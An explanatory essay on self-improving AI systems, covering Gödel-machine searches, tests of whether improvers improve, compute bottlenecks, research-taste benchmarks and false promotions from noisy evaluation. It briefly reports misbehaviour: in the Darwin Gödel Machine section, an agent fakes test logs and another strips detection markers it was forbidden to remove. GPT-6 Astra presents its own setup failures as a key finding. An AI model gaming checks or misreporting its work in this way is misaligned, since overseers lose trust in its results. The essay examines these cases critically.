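Some systems search for improvements to their own code. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change itself only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so later systems test their changes instead.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the best-known example. The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, it selects an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code, for example by adding a better tool for viewing files. The system then tests the new version on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive with its score. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, including one that scored worse than its parent.

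On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came entirely from the scaffold. The changes also worked beyond the model and tasks they were developed on. The new scaffolds helped when Sakana AI put a different model inside them, and an agent that had improved only on Python tasks did better in other languages too.

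Sakana AI tested two parts of the design by removing them. The system did far worse when the agent that made the edits could not itself improve, and it also did worse without the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far would have discarded them.

The same experiments produced some false successes. An agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and later treated that log as real. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such behavior, which they detected using markers in the agent's output. Some versions solved the problem. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers caught it because the system keeps a record of every change.

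Sakana AI assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since it improves itself by writing code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the best score reached by any of an agent's descendants with the measure each system used to choose which agent to modify next. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on the agent's own score, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. An agent's own score was therefore a weak guide to what its descendants would achieve.

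The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent by the share of attempted tasks that it and its descendants have solved. Suppose every agent attempts 10 tasks. Agent A solves 6 and its two children solve 4 each, while agent B solves 5 and its two children solve 6 and 7. A has the better score of its own, but its lineage has solved 14 tasks out of 30 and B's has solved 18, so the system would be more likely to modify B next. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the descendants' best results, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid circular reasoning.

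The Huxley–Gödel Machine also tests agents more efficiently. It assigns one task at a time, so it can drop an unpromising agent early and test another instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the early ones.

The new method's advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine was clearer in processor time than in the quality of the agents it found. Both started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks. The new method found one that solved 34 and the Darwin Gödel Machine found one that solved 32, a difference that could easily be luck. But the new method needed 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it edited some agents while testing others.

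In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the agent the search started from, so the improvement carried over to new tasks but was smaller there.

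Both machines edit only scaffolds, a small part of the design space. A new scaffold can go straight to testing because nobody has to train a model first. A search that changed the training method or the weights would lose much of that convenience.

Both also rely on a fixed benchmark, which can't show which agent is best once every agent solves every task. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes a 2026 method, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that improves the evaluator along with the agents. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase of the search so that scores are comparable. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores and begins the next phase.

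The Cambridge team and its partners used the method to develop AI writers and reviewers of scientific papers, and AI writers and graders of mathematical proofs. The graders became 9% more accurate, as measured against known answers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted the paper writers' work 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as before.

The gains for writers are less certain, because the panels included an evaluator that the system had developed. When the team removed this evaluator from the panel for proofs, the system's proof writer scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 for a human-designed writer. The trusted examples also set a new limit, because the system can replace its evaluator only as long as someone can supply examples hard enough to show which evaluator is better. The team calls the work preliminary.

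### Do they get better at improving?

The results so far concern better products, such as a more capable coding agent or a less deceptive model. A runaway process would also need to improve the improver, the part of the system that proposes and selects changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems that appeared by October 2026. In 90 of these, researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and in 26 of the 90 they claimed to have produced a better improver. In only four of the 26 did they compare an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget.

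This comparison is called a swap test. The experimenter makes two identical copies of one system, then has the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other, with the same resources. The experimenter then tests both resulting systems on tasks that neither improver used. If the later improver's system does better, the later improver is better at improving systems, at least from that starting point.

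An ordinary run cannot establish this, because the system and its improver change together. The early improver works only on the early system, and the late improver only on the late one. If the late improver achieves a larger gain, it may be more skilled, or the late system may be easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which the choice of improver makes no difference at all:

| Starting system | Gain with the early improver | Gain with the late improver |
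|---|---|---|
| Early system | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Late system | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The run provides only the top-left and bottom-right entries. Each improver would have done equally well in the other's place, so the rise in gain from 0.1 to 0.8 is not evidence that the improver got better. Matching the two systems' starting scores would not solve this problem, because both already start at zero in this example.

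Test scores can also understate an improver's progress. As a system approaches a perfect score, its gains shrink even if its improver is getting better, so a slowdown doesn't prove that the improver has stopped improving.

Most of the 26 studies did make a related comparison, and the new process performed better in nearly all of these. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, much as Sakana AI did. This comparison can show that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so it does not show that the late improver would beat the early one on the same system.

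In three of the four swap tests, the later improver outperformed the earlier one. In Tan and colleagues' test, for example, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, while the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. In the fourth test, the self-improved version of a program called STOP was better when it ran on GPT-4, but not on two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver's advantage can therefore depend on the model that carries out its instructions.

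Another system, AIDE², was tested in a similar comparison, but its developers did not claim that it had found a better improver. They did three runs each, from the same start, with an agent the system had discovered and one that people had designed. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

Luck may also explain some of the results. Only 20 of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs, so most provide little evidence of how often their systems would succeed. The count also leaves out unpublished company work and papers that use other names for self-improvement. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made many mistakes in a sample that people checked, but an independent coder reviewed all the comparisons between improvers.

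Even a convincing swap test measures only one step. An improver that adds 7.2 points where its predecessor added 4.9 might produce a successor that adds 10, or one that adds 7.3. To support the absolute claim, researchers would have to repeat the test over many generations and find that the advantage kept growing.

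## Do the hardware and time that tests need cancel the advantage?

Most of the fast searches that have succeeded so far used tests that needed little hardware or time, such as running a proof checker or training for half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Testing a candidate for the next leading model takes far more chips and time, and an AI can't get more chips by copying itself.

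### More researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs for experiments, and a typical experiment needs 10 of them for 50 hours. The company can finish 336 experiments a week, or three to four for each of its 100 researchers. If 10,000 copies of an AI replace the researchers, each copy can run one experiment about every 30 weeks. The copies can propose many more candidates and plan each experiment much more carefully, but the company still gets 336 results a week.

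Each copy also occupies chips that the company could have used for experiments, whereas a person's thinking uses none of the company's hardware.

Economists have a standard model for problems like this. It treats the pace of research as the product of two inputs, compute and labour, where labour means thinking about research, whether people or machines do it. The most important number in the model describes how easily one input can replace the other. If they replace each other easily, a company that is short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they don't, extra thinking soon stops helping. The formula is

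Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of research, C is compute and L is labour. All three are measured relative to today's levels, so they start at 1. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily the inputs replace each other. At ρ = 1 the inputs add up. When ρ is negative, they are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other.

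Suppose C stays at 1, *a* is 0.5 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). Research can then become at most twice as fast at ρ = −1, and at most 2⁵, or 32, times as fast at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of C × L, which has no ceiling, and positive values of ρ give no ceiling either. The table shows the pace of research, relative to today's, for several amounts of labour.

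| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

At ρ = −1 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can be sped up. With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The value of ρ makes a large difference only when labour grows far more than tenfold.

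The ceiling is a^(1/ρ), so it also depends on *a*. At ρ = −0.2, it is 32 if *a* is 0.5, about 410 if *a* is 0.3, and about 6 if *a* is 0.7. For a company that divides its research budget well, *a* is the share it currently spends on compute. A company that spends most of its budget on compute therefore has less to gain from unlimited labour.

In this model, extra labour slows research only if it takes chips from experiments, as copies may do. Suppose ρ is −1 and the company could add 100 times its human labour by using all its chips to run copies. If it gives copies a tenth of the chips, its labour rises to 11 times its original level and research goes 1.66 times as fast. If it gives them half, its labour rises to 51 times its original level, but research is 1% slower than before the copies arrived.

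### Evidence from four companies

Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates from other fields range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that progress from software alone would soon be limited by compute.

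Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used data from four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. The data covered headcount, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy more of it per researcher. The size of that increase shows how well compute can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and there is no ceiling.

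Their first calculation uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour replace each other easily. If the relative price of compute halves, a company will use about six times as much compute per researcher.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the company's main training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

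The two versions disagree because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment, one the size of a leading model, cost more each year. Over the same period, wages became a smaller share of the companies' research spending. If compute is priced by the unit, that shift suggests the companies were replacing labor with compute as it got cheaper, but if it is priced by the near-frontier experiment, they probably couldn't do without the experiments even as these got more expensive.

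Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for every company in every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but it treats raw compute as the right measure. If that were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The data also included only 27 observations, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and similar sources.

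The sign of ρ is much more important for the absolute claim than for the relative one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φF^λ.

Here θ is a constant and F is research effort, which combines compute and labour as in the formula above. The exponent φ sets whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises F. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, F has an upper limit, and growth becomes explosive only when φ itself is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce explosive growth.

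### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually limit progress, but he expects the limit to come late. His best guess is that ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the economists' estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands or more. Another is that the estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

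These are good reasons to distrust the figure of −0.4, but the true value could be higher or lower. The survey is more informative, though it records only eight people's guesses.

Davidson also points out that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms learn to organize their work around whatever they have in abundance. People take years to do this, but he suggests that fast AI systems might take days or weeks. As an extreme case, he mentions that AI systems could replace compute entirely with thought, by reasoning through an experiment's arithmetic. He agrees that this is not feasible, and uses it only to show that the formula must fail somewhere. It would save nothing for systems that run on chips, since a language model needs far more computing to reason through a network's arithmetic than a computer needs to run the network.

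A more serious reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If an AI makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The supply of experiments, which was supposed to be fixed, then grows along with labour. Sceptics answer that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not increase this number, because they also make the company's largest models more capable, so a near-frontier experiment still takes the same fraction of the chips.

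Davidson has two answers. Researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. And if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments, but progress did not slow.

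The number of researchers and the total amount of research compute grew over the same decade, which may have hidden the effect. If so, more people and more small experiments made up for the missing large ones, which is the kind of replacement Davidson has in mind. The history is therefore strong evidence against a fixed recipe, but weaker evidence about a future in which labour grows a thousandfold and compute doesn't grow at all, because nothing like that happened.

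Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could save compute by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failures early and making every piece of software more efficient. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he allows that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up.

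Finally, he notes that people can improve an AI system in many ways, and that the bottleneck would have to block all of them. Scaffolds are the clearest example, since the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own scaffold without any training. But nobody has shown how much a better scaffold can improve the performance of a fixed model.

### Small experiments and long training runs

This dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a company can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many on the same hardware. Human researchers already use small experiments this way, so an AI gains an advantage only if it is better than they are at predicting full-scale results.

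Small experiments mislead when the effect of a change depends on scale. Suppose change A cuts the cost of training by 6% in an experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, and change B cuts it by 2%. With every tenfold increase in compute, A's saving falls by two percentage points and B's rises by one. At full scale, A saves nothing and B saves 5%, so a researcher who relied on the small test would pick the wrong change. A second pair of experiments at a hundredth of full scale would reveal the trend, with A saving 4% and B saving 3%, but the two pairs together use 11 times as much compute as the first pair alone.

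Trends seen in small models can also fail to hold in larger ones. Training that is stable in a small model may become unstable in a large one, and if a small model can't do a task at all, testing it can't show which of two changes would help a large model do the task better. Whitfill and Wu suggest that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2 may have been bad for GPT-4, a far larger model. The methods that AI agents found for fixing faults in small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, but that increase is small compared with a factor of a thousand.

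The only sure way to learn how a change behaves at full scale is a full training run, which can take months for a leading model. Suppose a company spends nine months looking for improvements and then three months training its next model. An AI that searches 100 times as fast would cut the nine months to less than three days, but training would still take three months. New models would arrive almost four times as often, and even an instant search would only raise that to four times. The company would also have at most four chances a year to find faults that appear only at full scale.

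More chips can shorten a training run, but only up to a point, because training adjusts the weights in sequential steps. Better algorithms could shorten it too, though a company may prefer to use the gain to train a more capable model. Some improvements don't need a full run, such as the repairs that Claude Sonnet 5 made to a stronger model, which took 60 hours. A search limited to such changes can iterate much faster, but it leaves out new network designs and most changes to the original training data.

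### Doing more with fewer experiments

If compute is scarce, a researcher who learns more from each experiment has an advantage that extra copies can't provide. Skill at designing experiments and reading their results is called experimental taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure research taste in language models, describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher with good taste picks the right experiment to run.

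Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this multiplier directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks, including selecting training data, training small language models, modeling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task's score can keep improving well beyond what experts achieve. They keep the tasks secret but published an unused one as an example. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in all nine.

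Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents to separate taste from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model under test then designs the next experiment. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single GPU and up to 120 hours in total. The model can see its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a held-out test.

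The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same coding agent and the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each was paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

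If an expert reached a score after 40 hours of GPU time and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers varied widely between them. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The comparison was demanding because it measured a model's average over six attempts against the best of a small group of people.

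In the formula for research output, experimental taste multiplies C, so better taste raises the ceiling on output, while more copies only bring output closer to it. At ρ = −0.2, a multiplier of 2.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to 74. The multiplier is limited, because even a researcher who guessed the best design at once would still have to build and test it. If that took two hours on one of these tasks, the multiplier for that task could not exceed 20.

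The multiplier has recently grown faster than final scores. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then (with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores, measured from a naive solution at 0 to the best expert's at 1, have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no significant break. Both trends can hold because scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so a model whose curve is slightly higher than an expert's can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5 needs much less compute to match an expert's result, but by the end of the 40 hours it scores only 1.14.

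The experiment also gives rare direct evidence of labour replacing compute. Claude Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 when Jaffe and Sherburn set it to think as little as possible, and 1.29 at the maximum setting. They then made it keep thinking while it waited for results, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. The extra thinking seemed to multiply its efficiency by a further 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this gain could be luck.

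More thinking doesn't always help. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) had models choose between courses of action partway through long tasks, and found that a larger reasoning budget did not make their choices more accurate. It suggests that the evidence for the right choice appeared only later in the work. If so, a researcher has to do that work to get the evidence, however much they think beforehand.

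A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. The best models' error was halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation in training allows. The models still cannot predict the results of many experiments.

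The main doubt about the multiplier of 2.3 is whether it would hold in a company's own research. The tasks use one GPU, and scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes. A multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware. This is not equivalent to half the hardware, because running experiments in a longer series allows more rounds of learning than running a large batch at once. The tasks also have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of them, the multiplier of Opus 5 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts did not try this harder version, so nobody knows how much their results would have fallen.

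The models also did not win through original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final solutions. Some followed existing recipes, many combined published techniques, and a few modified a published technique. Every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so this doesn't weaken the comparison with humans, but the benchmark provides little evidence about discoveries on the scale of the transformer.

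An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At most $100 of that was for the GPU, so the agents' thinking and coding cost more than the experiments. The experts' attempts cost $9,123 each, mostly in pay. For the cost of one expert attempt, a company could therefore run about 30 attempts by the model, if it had enough GPUs.

### Deciding what to work on

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem and a way to tell whether a solution is good. In practice, someone first has to choose the problem and the general approach, and a bad choice can waste more compute than a badly designed experiment.

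*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The right answer is the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

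Baig and colleagues approximated the human figure by picking one researcher at random to score each proposal, often a different one for each half of a pair, and counting how often the preferred proposal got the higher score. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. Agreement was only 53% before discussion and filtering. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements, while the models could not. The reply was that it is fairer to vary a model's reasoning effort, and Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

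Baig and colleagues found that other leading models did worse. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Still, almost all the models scored close to chance, so they show little sign of sharing the researchers' preferences.

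Those preferences may be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals. *rTaste* (2026) describes an earlier case in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers put the ideas into practice. It also cites evidence that models asked whether a proposal is sound are strongly biased towards approving it.

Coming up with proposals is a different skill from judging them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. They then measured how well the proposals matched the papers human researchers published in 2026, and compared this with how well those papers matched one another. The models reached about 26% of the human baseline in the papers they cited and 18%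 in their ideas. The models were much better at finding the problems that people went on to study than the methods people used.

Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, but the match with human work improved only slightly before leveling off. We would expect this if copies of an AI system share the same blind spots, which would limit the value of running more of them.

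A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 could still be good, so 11 reviewers compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the chances of success at 50 for the models' proposals and 71 for the human papers. Proposals that matched no human paper were rated lowest, at 47. But the models were mostly small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none was a top model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Agreement with human researchers is also a doubtful measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers.

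Epoch AI's tests cover whole pieces of work, from planning a project to writing up its results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

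Such weaknesses wasted compute in an earlier round. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

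## How does a fast search mistake noise for improvement?

The estimates of what speed and copying add assumed that every test score is exact. But a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks a system might face, so a candidate can outscore the current system by luck, and this happens more often when a search tests more candidates.

### The luckiest of a hundred

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, like SWE-bench Verified, and on 10% of them, or 50 tasks, either the candidate or the incumbent succeeds and the other fails. If the two systems are equally good, the candidate's wins minus its losses will average zero, but in a single test the result will typically differ from zero by about √50, or 7 tasks. That is 1.4 percentage points on the whole benchmark, and it is called the standard error. When the true difference between the systems is small, the standard error is √(*d*/*n*), where *n*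 is the number of tasks and *d* is the share on which the results differ.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing systems task by task, because tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others. If each system solves half the tasks and the researcher compares only the two averages, the standard error is 3.2 points, more than twice as large as in the task-by-task comparison.

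Suppose a search tests 100 candidates, none of them any better than the incumbent. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the luckiest candidate will look about 3.5 points better than the incumbent. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

Usually some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which gives it about twice the variance of the true effects, so on average only a third of the winner's lead is real. The top scorer among 100 candidates will look about 4.3 points better but actually be about 1.4 points better. An exact test would have found one that was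 about 2.5 points better. Noise therefore reduces the search's gain by over 40%, but the search still makes progress.

A searcher with limited hardware must also decide whether to test more candidates or to test each one more thoroughly. With a million task runs, it could test 20,000 candidates on 50 tasks each, and the winner would be about 0.9 points better than the incumbent. Testing 2,000 candidates on 500 tasks each would raise the gain to 2.0 points, and testing 300 on about 3,300 each would raise it to 2.5. Reducing the number further doesn't help, since 100 candidates on 10,000 tasks each would gain 2.4. Copies of an AI that propose thousands more candidates can therefore make a search worse if the total number of task runs stays the same.

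Real benchmarks are often noisier than the simple formula predicts. Some ask several questions about one passage of text, and a system that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such benchmark, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error of a model's score. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different tries. Averaging several answers reduces this noise, but in Miller's example it removes at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

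Many researchers ignore or underestimate these errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the rankings were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a team's standard error is half what it should be, a test meant to pass 5% of worthless candidates will pass about 20%.

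### The price of a reliable test

A researcher can work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs:

*n* = *d*(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/Δ².

Here Δ is the true gain that the researcher wants to detect. A candidate passes if its measured gain is at least *z*₁ standard errors above zero, and *z*₂ adds a margin so that a candidate with a true gain of Δ usually passes. *z*₁ is 1.64 if the test is allowed to pass a candidate with no true gain 5% of the time, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if the test should detect a true gain of Δ 80% of the time. With *d* at 10% and a true gain of 1 point, the comparison needs about 6,200 tasks.

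A search makes many comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false promotion at 5%, the searcher can divide that 5% equally among them. With 1,600 comparisons, each is allowed about a 0.003% chance of a false promotion, which raises *z*₁ to 4.0 and the number of tasks needed to about 23,500.

| Comparisons | Tasks per comparison | Total task runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 17,100 | 1.7 million |
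| 1,600 | 23,500 | 38 million |
| 160,000 | 33,900 | 5.4 billion |

In the table, a searcher that goes from 1,600 candidates to 160,000 needs only 1.4 times as many tasks to test each one. But it has to run those tasks for every candidate, so total testing grows about 145-fold, and thinking faster doesn't reduce that amount.

The total running time depends on how long each task takes. GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate, running one candidate on 6,200 tasks would take more than 4,000 hours in total, however many copies shared the work. Someone would also have to write thousands of tasks.

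Large gains take far fewer tasks to detect, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 250 tasks, while detecting a gain of a tenth of a point takes over 600,000. Testing therefore requires few tasks early in a search, when large improvements are still available, and many more as they run out.

With too few tasks, even a properly run statistical test can produce mostly false promotions. On 500 tasks, a test at the 5% level detects a true 1-point gain only 17% of the time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have such a gain and the other 950 have no effect. About 9 of the 50 pass, along with about 48 of the 950, so roughly five promotions in six are false. An AI with better judgement about what to propose would improve these odds without any change to the test.

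### Three routes to a false promotion

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources, including the winner's curse and repeated testing. The winner's curse arises whenever a searcher picks the best of several candidates. With repeated testing, if a searcher tests worthless candidates one at a time at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 tests and over 99% after 100. Dividing the error budget among all the comparisons deals with both problems.

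The remaining source is harder to deal with. A searcher that reuses the same tasks can base new candidates on earlier results, and so fit them to the quirks of those tasks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, which require candidates to be independent of the test data.

Suppose the incumbent solves 250 of 500 tasks, and a searcher tries 100 small tweaks. Each tweak changes the result on a different five tasks, fixing some and breaking others. On new tasks, each tweak would break as many as it fixed. On these 500 tasks, however, about half the tweaks happen to fix more than they break, by an average of 1.9 tasks. The searcher combines those 50 tweaks into one candidate, which solves about 94 more of these tasks than the incumbent. The score rises from 50% to 69%, although the candidate would do no better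 than the incumbent on new tasks.

Dividing the error budget among the 101 comparisons would not prevent this. The combined candidate differs from the incumbent on 250 tasks, and its lead of 94 is almost six standard errors, enough to pass even a very strict test. The searcher only had to know whether each tweak came out ahead or behind, not its score.

### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues measured how often false promotions happen in a live search and tested REUSE, a method designed to prevent them. The task was to predict whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover from data such as elevation and soil. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed changes to a standard machine-learning program, altering at most two settings at a time. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates a round, so it could include up to 1,600 comparisons.

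The researchers ran each method 30 times with a test set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They then measured every promoted change on 50,000 held-out examples and counted the promotion as false if the change brought no gain there. This count is slightly noisy, because even 50,000 examples are too few to determine whether a very small effect is positive or negative.

| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Real gain in points, 2,000 examples | Real gain in points, 10,000 examples |
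|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the top scorer of each round (best-of-K) | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Edit one of the four best systems so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Choose what to edit as the Darwin Gödel Machine does | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 4.03 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% among 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

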